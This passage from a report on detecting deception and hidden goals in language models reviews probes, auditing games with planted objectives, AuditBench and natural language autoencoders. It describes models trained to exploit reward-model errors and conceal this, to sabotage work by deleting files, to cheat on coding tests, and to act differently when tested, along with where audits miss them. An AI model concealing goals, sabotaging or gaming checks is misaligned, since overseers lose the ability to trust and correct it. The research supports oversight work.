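Smith, Chughtai and Nanda consider several ways around these problems and find none sufficient. Researchers can look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, as Hollinsworth and colleagues later did, but they still have to establish what the model believes. They can label responses using the model's written reasoning, but this misses any deception the model doesn't write down. They can train a false belief into a model, but then they need to check that the model holds it. They can study agents doing realistic work, but the agents' behaviour has many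 possible explanations. They can also hope that a probe trained on simple lies will work on strategic ones. This may be true, but they cannot test it without examples of strategic deception.

Cooney and colleagues add that the problem is circular, because researchers can prove that a test model is lying only if they can already detect the lie. The tests therefore leave out lies that nobody can yet detect, which probably makes them easier than detecting lies in practice. Even the labels on simple lies can be unreliable. When they used another model to check Llama's answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions in *Liars' Bench*, its judgements conflicted with 34 per cent of the labels on supposed lies.

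The measured results still have some value despite this argument. A probe that catches known falsehoods could help protect borrowers, who lose money whether or not the model misled them strategically. It would also suit the EU's code of practice, which defines deception by behaviour. The argument is much stronger when a developer cites a probe as evidence that its model is not scheming against its testers, because nobody has a confirmed set of scheming models on which to measure the probe's detection rate.

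Smith, Chughtai and Nanda see promise in agents that take actions, because an action can contradict a statement. For example, if an agent deletes a file and then tells its user the file was never there, the record of its actions is strong evidence about what it knew.

### One million conversations

Even a probe with a high, well-measured detection rate can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a company runs a probe on a million conversations, of which 100 are deceptive. The probe catches 95 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest conversations.

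| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The probe flags about 10,100 conversations, of which about 95, or roughly 1 in 106, are deceptive. A flagged conversation is therefore about 99 per cent likely to be honest, though someone who knew only that the probe was "95 per cent accurate" might assume it was almost certainly deceptive.

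The company can't tell from the total number of flags whether any conversations are deceptive. If every conversation were honest, it would expect 10,000 flags, and the actual number would often be about 100 higher or lower by chance. The 100 deceptive conversations raise the expected total by only 94.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 with no drop in the detection rate. A sample of 1,000 ordinary conversations is far too small to establish such a rate. To be 95 per cent confident of having reached it, the company would need to see no false alarms in roughly 30,000 honest conversations. At the rates from its hidden-goal test, the newer probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues would flag about 30,100 of the million conversations, and 94 of those flags would be correct.

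The probe is still useful. A flagged conversation is almost a hundred times more likely to be deceptive than a randomly chosen one, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance. At five minutes per conversation, staff could review the flagged ones in about 840 hours, compared with more than 83,000 hours for the full million. They would find most of the lies, provided they could recognise them.

The company could also pass the flagged conversations to a slower and more expensive monitor, such as a second language model. If this monitor kept 90 per cent of the lies and wrongly kept 1 per cent of the honest conversations, staff would have about 186 conversations to read, 86 of them deceptive. This assumes that the two tools make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to mistake fiction for lying, many more false alarms will get through.

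A probe is most informative where lies are common. If a developer sets up 200 test conversations and the model lies in half of them, the same probe would flag about 96, 95 of them correctly. It would therefore be better suited to examining a suspicious incident, or comparing two versions of a model on a difficult test, than to concluding from a single flag in everyday use that a model lied.

### One layer of defence

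Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, argues that current lines of research are unlikely to produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, through interpretability or any other method. Nanda's reasons are that interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no ground truth to check the results against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. Behavioural tests are limited too, because a sufficiently intelligent system could get around them.

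In the post, Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, still recommends using internal evidence alongside other safeguards, such as situations designed to tempt a model into revealing its intentions. A model that gets past one safeguard may fail to get past another. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda described becoming "a big convert to probes", calling them simple, boring and effective. By December 2025, Nanda explained in a talk, the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and towards methods it could test on current ones.

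The case for several layers depends on their failing in different ways. A probe can complement a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because it might still work if that reasoning became misleading. It adds less if the developer chose and tuned both on the same artificial lies. One reader who replied to Nanda's post doubted that anyone could convince others they had found a deceptive AI without behavioural evidence. A regulator that wanted to restrict a model would probably face the same resistance, so a probe's flag is most useful as a reason to look for other evidence.

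Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they consider plausible, is that a detector can contribute to an investigation even if it sometimes responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. The strong hope, which they consider well out of reach for current methods, is that it could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95 per cent probability". Later results from Hollinsworth and colleagues make the weak hope more credible but don't supply the missing examples that the strong hope requires.

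Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid setting it off without becoming more honest. A regulator who receives a probe's results should therefore ask whether the developer used that probe, or a similar one, while training the model.

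## Finding hidden goals: audits of models with a planted objective

A deception probe scores one response at a time. A regulator may also want to know whether many responses that look harmless individually serve an objective the developer never intended. To test how well auditors can detect such objectives, researchers have planted them in models and asked colleagues or AI agents to find them.

### What it means for a model to have a goal

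Suppose the language model that recommended the more expensive loan also steers users towards the lender's own insurance and leaves out the late-payment fee. These could be three separate habits or all come from one objective, such as increasing the lender's revenue. The two explanations lead to different predictions about untested situations, such as a borrower asking whether to repay early. A model with only the three habits might give sound advice, but one with the revenue objective would tend to discourage early repayment because the lender would lose interest payments. If the model keeps behaving as the objective predicts, researchers have grounds for saying that it has that objective. This operational sense of intent, in which one aim explains many behaviours and predicts new ones, doesn't require the model to be conscious.

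In law, intent helps a court decide whether to hold someone responsible. If a human adviser is on trial for fraud, the court asks about her state of mind when she advised a particular client, including whether she meant to mislead him. A single act can be enough, even if it was out of character. The operational test needs a pattern across many situations, and it is used to predict behaviour, not to assign blame. Courts also infer intent from conduct, but they attribute it to people and organisations, not to software. Evidence that a model pursues the lender's revenue would not establish that its developer wanted this, but a developer that read the evidence and released the model anyway would find it hard to plead ignorance in court.

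### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a model that met the operational test and challenged four teams to work out what was wrong with it.

The planted objective relied on a weakness in a common training method. Developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judgement in scoring a chatbot's responses. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot may learn to exploit them. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes. One was giving a high score to any recipe that contained chocolate, even a recipe for an omelette.

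They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku in two stages. The training data for the first stage included artificial documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study that catalogued all 52 biases. In the second stage, they trained the model to exploit 47 of them. At first the model readily stated that its goal was a high score, so they also trained it never to disclose this, partly by training it on the claim that reward models penalise such statements.

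The researchers held back five of the 52 biases to test whether the model had acquired an objective or only 47 habits. The only link between the 52 behaviours was the information that reward models favoured them, so a model that had learned 47 separate habits would not be expected to display the other five. The trained model also exploited biases outside the 47, and on that basis the researchers said that it was pursuing high scores.

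The four teams knew that the model had a problem, but not what the problem was or how the researchers had trained the model. Only three teams could search a representative sample of the training data. After the teams had done some open-ended investigation, the organisers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. They asked for its root cause and a list of everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to attribute the behaviour to errors in reward models and give the full list.

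Auditors found many oddities just by talking to the model. It put chocolate in a sushi recipe and explained vaguely that this added depth of flavour. When asked to rate its own personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. Some auditors wrote the opening words of the model's answer, phrased as a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. Auditors also used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features in the model's activations.

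Three of the four teams won, and the one that failed was the team without the training data. The winners found the small set of training documents that described the biases, which took one researcher on the best-performing team 90 minutes. The teams could then read the list of biases there or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. Anthropic cautions against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and points out that a real flaw may not have a small set of documents that fully explains it.

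### What interpretability added

The team that took 90 minutes gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One was a feature for biases in reward models, and the training texts that activated it most strongly included the documents about the fictitious study. The team seemed to have extracted hidden information from the model's activations.

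Anthropic then tried a much simpler method, using the same sentence as a query in a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning. The search found the crucial documents just as effectively. The sentence and the documents both concerned AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so finding the documents did not require access to the model's internals.

The autoencoder was more useful when auditors started from a particular behaviour. When they searched the training data for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe, they found only other recipes. But the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some for reward-model biases as well as the expected ones for cooking. By switching the bias features on and off, researchers could show that these features helped cause the model to add the chocolate. Interpretability therefore connected a behaviour to its source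 and provided causal evidence for the connection, which searching the data could not do. However, auditors needed only the data to find the documents, and finding them decided the outcome of the game.

Later experiments suggest that the autoencoder's success also depended on those documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, report that AI agents playing the same game could win with an autoencoder trained on the documents, but failed with one trained on data that left them out. In their own tests they trained a sparse autoencoder only on generic text, and it did not reliably help agents in any configuration. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a biased reward model. (Natural language autoencoders, the subject of the next section,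 did help agents win without the training data.)

Agents that could search only the first-stage data did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages and searched there.

A developer that reports searching a model's features for hidden goals should therefore disclose what text it used to train the autoencoder that extracted them. An outside auditor might learn more from a searchable copy of the training data than from the model's activations. However, searching the full data behind a commercial model would take far more work than searching a sample prepared for an auditing game.

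### Automated auditors

Researchers can repeat an audit with AI agents often enough to measure a success rate, because the agents start afresh each time, whereas a human team knows the answer after one game. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 per cent. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used the game while developing the agent.

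One game with one planted objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess. Without that second step, the models trained on documents confessed on about half of the test prompts.

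An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always hold ordinary conversations with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It ended each attempt with ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, from many automatically generated openings | 58.0% |
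| The model writes the user's messages, in many generated settings | 53.2% |
| The model continues answers that another model has begun, in many generated settings | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to activations. Having the model write the user's messages worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how it treated staff of different companies. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped with this behaviour.

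Those tools sometimes helped elsewhere. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. In the version that was easiest to audit, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using conversation alone, 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Across all the models, however, sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

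Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it was given. The sparse autoencoder provided a strong clue by identifying a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty caused a different problem, because the steered models often admitted to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in and the agent wasted time on false leads.

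A developer who reports that a tool can reveal hidden goals may have tested it by asking a judge who already knew the goal whether the tool's output pointed to it. An auditor who doesn't know the goal has to think of the right hypothesis among many, so a regulator should ask how often whole investigations succeed.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when tools that examine a model's internals reveal more than questioning the model does. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules based on one to four of ten facts. Some models explained their rules truthfully, some gave false explanations and some were not trained to explain themselves. An agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others. When the explanations were truthful, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When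 they were false or missing, methods that measure how sensitive the decision is to each fact improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

Human judgement can still make a large difference. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a shortened version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting files, and included two models without this training. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The researcher classified all five correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97 per cent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 per cent for each of the other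 two.

The automated tester's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two, but this evidence was lost when the system condensed thousands of conversations into one report. A regulator who received only that report would have missed the other two. The researcher's success is also limited evidence about hidden goals, because nobody had trained these models to conceal what they were doing, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

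### From planted goals to natural ones

Researchers can check an audit's findings against a goal they planted, but a goal that arises by accident during ordinary training may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small, interpretable part of the model's internals, which may make the model easier to audit.

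In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give very small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. An investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average. The rate was only 10.8 per cent when the researchers wove the quirk into part of the model's normal training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and only 16.3 per cent when the model learned the quirk by imitating the outputs of another model that had it.

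However, more realistic models are sometimes easier to read. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, audited 163 models with planted medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An interpretability tool recovered more information about this racial bias from models that had kept more of their original medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, it recovered less from those that had kept more of their general conversational ability. The damage from crude training can hide a planted behaviour as well as expose it.

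The most direct evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected unexpected responses to real users' prompts and established their causes by editing the prompts. In one case, a Gemma model misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

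They then gave an AI agent each conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. This is a version of the operational test, because a good explanation should predict what happens in a new case. Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders had all helped in earlier games with planted behaviours, but none of them improved the agent's predictions here. The result was the same with models from three different companies as the agent.

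Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because narrow training often leaves a concept active where it doesn't belong, such as reward models in the middle of a recipe, so an auditor can look for whatever seems out of place. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually something already in the conversation. The tools' output often included both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never linked the two causally.

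This result is a good reason not to assume that a success rate from planted goals applies to natural ones, but it doesn't settle whether the tools would find a natural hidden goal. A misread parameter name is a mistake rather than a goal, and a persistent goal might leave a more distinctive trace across many conversations. The experiment also excluded methods that alter activations, because they would have come close to revealing the answer.

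### Measuring what auditors miss

The main argument for planting goals is that nobody has found another way to measure how often auditors miss a hidden goal. The truth about naturally occurring misalignment is often unknown, as *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes, and strategic deception poses the same problem for probes. The experiments by Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem only partly, because they test whether a tool can explain a behaviour that someone has already noticed, while regulators worry more about behaviours that nobody has noticed.

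Zhong and colleagues add that failures on planted cases are informative even if the cases are unrealistic, because a method that can't recover a simple rule under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument is persuasive for their tidy decision rules, but Wang and colleagues' results weaken it as a general principle, because a badly trained test model can be harder to interpret than a natural one. Success on planted cases is weaker evidence than failure, since it may depend on traces that a natural goal would not leave.

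The reply justifies using planted goals, but not relying on a single miss rate. In *AuditBench*, the best tool found 86.6 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest models to audit. Among the hardest models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how they were trained. Sheshadri and colleagues note that nobody knows which training method best approximates a future frontier model, so a developer should test its auditors on models trained with several methods and report each result separately.

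A developer also needs to measure false alarms. Every model in *AuditBench* had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would accuse a sound model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. It has five models that misbehave only when the prompt signals little oversight, and it pairs each with a control trained on the same prompts but with well-behaved answers. If auditors flag four of the five misbehaving models but also three of the five controls, their tool is much less useful than it would seem from the first result alone.

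## Turning activations into text, and the language of mind-reading

Probes and sparse autoencoders give an auditor scores or labelled features, which the auditor must still interpret. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of English. The public announcement, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The tool has helped auditors find things they had missed with older methods. It also produces many false statements, and a regulator who takes its output for a model's thoughts could easily trust it too much.

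### How the tool works

The tool consists of two models, a verbaliser and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If it succeeds, the description must contain a lot of information about the activation.

The researchers give the verbaliser a fixed prompt with an instruction to write a description, and they replace the numbers that would normally represent one of the prompt's tokens with the activation. The reconstructor runs the description through the same layers that produced the original activation, then uses a learned formula to convert the result into an estimate of that activation.

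Let h be an activation, z the verbaliser's description of it, and R(z) the activation that the reconstructor builds from z. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the true activation. The verbaliser generates several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to generate the kind that led to the best reconstruction.

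Researchers report the outcome as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the description and always answered with h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7. The versions for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE measures how closely the reconstructed activations match the originals, not what share of the statements in the descriptions are true.

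The loss does not require the descriptions to be readable, and in some early experiments the verbaliser's text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore began with a summarisation task. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what came next, focusing on what the model must be "thinking about". They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This stage alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbaliser's writing close to the style it had learned.

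Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. Dubach (2026) points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that the descriptions sound like inner monologue partly because of this stage. A description that sounds like someone thinking aloud is therefore weak evidence that anything like that was happening in the model.

### What the descriptions have revealed

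In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". The description of the activation at the end of that line suggested the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to mention a mouse instead, and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

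The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made the model more likely to write that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to rule this out with another experiment. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference. This made odd answers more common than steering in a random direction did, which is better evidence that the descriptions captured something that influenced the choice. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

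The tool was most useful in explaining why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or other languages. The descriptions referred to the eventual language long before the model used it. In one conversation, they mentioned Russian before the user had written "vodka", the first plausible clue. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated training prompts into English and left the answers in the original language. They confirmed this by finding examples in the training data.

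*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether descriptions of a model's activations can contain information that the model fails to report when asked. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which an author wrote a book, or an essay writer's native language. It was given either the text itself or descriptions of its own activations while it read the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question.

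This advantage may not carry over to leading models. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so it had less hidden knowledge of this kind to reveal. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, earlier tools' descriptions of activations added nothing to what another model could work out from the original input. A developer that reports a discovery made with such a tool should therefore check whether a model that reads only the transcript would have made the same discovery.

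Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried the tool on the auditing game described earlier, in which a version of Claude secretly exploited errors in reward models. According to Anthropic, AI agents that had the tool but no access to the training data found the hidden motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

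The improvement is large, but most attempts still failed. If each attempt had a 13 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one correct report. But the auditor would expect only two or three of the 20 reports to be correct, and would need some way to recognise them.

The researchers also had an advantage that an ordinary auditor would lack, since earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors in a layer just before the middle of the model. They trained the tool on activations from that layer. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the idea that connected them. Bazzani and Mossing have since built a version that reads 28 layers at once. It was better at revealing information that appeared mainly in early layers, such as a secret word that researchers had trained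 a model to conceal.

### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, by counting how often the model writes that it suspects a test. With the natural language autoencoder, they can also look for suspicions the model doesn't write down.

Anthropic reported signs of such awareness in 16 per cent of tests that gave Claude a chance to take destructive actions while coding, although Claude's output never mentioned it. The figure was 26 per cent for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and under 1 per cent for real conversations on Claude's website.

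These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers counted. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and counted the response if another model judged that any of the descriptions referred to a test. If descriptions mention a test independently of one another, a rate of 26 per cent requires only about 0.6 per cent of them to do so. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 would then raise the rate to about 45 per cent, with no change in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their choice of method arbitrary and recommend using the percentages only for comparisons.

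Coding sessions are a closer match for a coding benchmark than general conversations are. The tool flagged 2 of 50 internal sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4 per cent as a rough level of background noise, but with only 50 sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. The tool probably does flag the benchmark more often than real use, but the size of the difference is much less certain than "26 per cent against under 1 per cent" suggests.

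Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes that someone is testing it, so the researchers made the belief more or less likely and checked whether their measure moved in the same direction. The measure rose when they steered the model towards recognising tests and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. One exam question about identifying a chemical became a casual message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. The measure fell or stayed the same in all 11 cases, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

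These checks show that the tool detects something connected with tests. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the checks don't show that this something is a belief. The results would look the same if the activations represented artificial wording or the usual format of a benchmark. One description counted as a sign of awareness was "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognise a familiar kind of problem without expecting anyone to grade its answer.

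The measure can also miss awareness that the model has put in writing. In one simulation, Claude learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair, which gave it an opportunity for blackmail. Claude stated its suspicion of a test more often than the tool detected any. This was partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but even the descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. A regulator should therefore not accept a low reading from this tool as evidence that a model was unaware of being tested.

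### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined the four versions of the tool that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the statements in the tool's descriptions were contradicted or unsupported by the text the model had been reading. The descriptions were still informative. A separate model that saw only a description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

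One example shows how both results are possible. The text gave a performer's stage name, Jonn Hart, and was partway through his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly said that the passage was about someone's real name, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a similar pattern in Claude. Descriptions were more often right about general themes than about specific details, and statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more reliable.

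Better reconstruction hasn't made false statements less common. In Anthropic's experiments, their rate stayed roughly level as training improved the FVE. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported statements and writing defects increased with the FVE. A different training method they developed limited the increase but did not eliminate it.

The reason is that most individual statements have little effect on the score. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims from descriptions of Qwen's activations with a false alternative. Only about 2 per cent of the replacements made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Dingeto treats this as a lower limit because the test sometimes misses claims that matter. Still, paraphrasing a description did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the important words ruined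 it, which suggests the score depends mostly on the general subject.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a deeper problem is that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose the loan-recommending model from earlier produces an activation with the description "comparison of two loans, emphasis on the fixed rate; the model is hiding the cheaper offer". The words about loans and fixed rates may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the score could be almost the same whether or not the model is hiding the offer. Even if the words about hiding improve the reconstruction, that shows only that they brought the copy closer to the original. To test whether the model is hiding the offer, researchers would have to change the activation and see whether the model began to mention the cheaper loan.

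Fraser-Taliente and colleagues largely agree, and recommend treating descriptions as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods, as they did with the training data behind the Russian answers. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice fails where people need it most, because nobody knows the true answer about a commercial model's hidden goals.

The reply is persuasive about certainty, but researchers can still test such hypotheses. For example, they could check whether the accusation about the cheaper loan predicts how the model treats other borrowers. In practice, the descriptions seldom make a claim precise enough to test. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments on naturally occurring behaviours, the descriptions explicitly linked cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the prompt changes that altered a model's behaviour.

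Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false statements in the descriptions by having a second model reward accurate claims and penalise inaccurate ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. The second model checked claims against the text and its likely continuations, and ignored claims about the inner state of the model being described because it could not verify them. The method therefore makes descriptions more accurate about what a model was reading, but does not directly correct false claims about that model's motives.

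The computation required limits how much of a model's activity anyone can examine this way. The tool generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing each token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for transcripts much longer than this, and many audits involve longer ones. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens so that one description could cover them all. This made it easier to detect when a model had invented information over a long passage, but harder to detect a secret word that showed up mainly at one point.

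### From the research paper to the headlines

The comparison between interpretability and medical scanning is older than this tool. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he bet strongly that a true "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

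In the essay, Amodei presented the scan as an aspiration. He opposed making such scans mandatory at that stage because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". Instead, he wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability before releasing a model.

The 2027 goal does not define "reliably" or "most", so outsiders would struggle to judge whether Anthropic had met it. The results from May 2026 fall well short of the goal on any ordinary reading of those words. Most attempts made without access to the training data failed to find one planted motive, even though the researchers knew which layer to examine.

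The medical comparison also suggests a kind of checking that does not yet exist for AI. Radiologists know what healthy tissue looks like, and doctors have compared scans with what surgeons later found. Nobody has a comparable record of commercial models with confirmed hidden goals. An MRI scanner works independently of the patient, but the verbaliser is a retrained copy of the model it describes and may share some of its blind spots.

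By the time of its 2026 announcement, Anthropic was using the present tense to write about reading thoughts. It wrote that activations "encode Claude's thoughts" and that the new method "does speak for itself—literally". The announcement still kept several of the paper's most important warnings, as this comparison of the two texts shows.

| Caveat | Research paper | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|
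| Descriptions contain invented details | Yes | Yes |
| Claims about a model's reasoning are hard to verify | Yes | Yes |
| Users should look for themes and confirm findings by other methods | Yes | Yes |
| The tool is too expensive to run on everything | Yes | Yes |
| The awareness percentages do not measure how strongly a model believes something | Yes | No |
| A prompt about what a model is "thinking" shaped the style of the descriptions | Yes | No |
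| The training objective does not require readable or meaningful text | Yes | No |
| The verbaliser may infer things that the activation does not contain | Yes | No |

Anthropic also called the auditing game a toy model of misalignment and said it interpreted the results cautiously. A careful reader would therefore learn from the announcement that descriptions can be wrong, but not that the 26 per cent depended on an arbitrary counting rule or that another model's guesses about thinking had shaped the style of the tool's descriptions. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach similarly complained that the press release omitted three structural problems acknowledged in the paper.

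Šekrst and Geld trace the talk of thoughts to the announcement and describe how it spread. The Japanese news site GIGAZINE described the tool as converting AI models' thoughts into language, and the Chinese outlet 36Kr said that an AI's "inner monologue" had been exposed. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not use neutral vocabulary in their paper either. Its abstract referred to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say" that it was being evaluated, although they explained later that they could not observe a model's beliefs.

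The pattern recurred in July with a different method. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) described a set of internal representations that Claude can report on and use in reasoning. They compared these representations to the information that people can consciously access, but defined the comparison by function and took no position on whether models have experiences. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), said that when Claude represents a word this way, the word is "on its mind".

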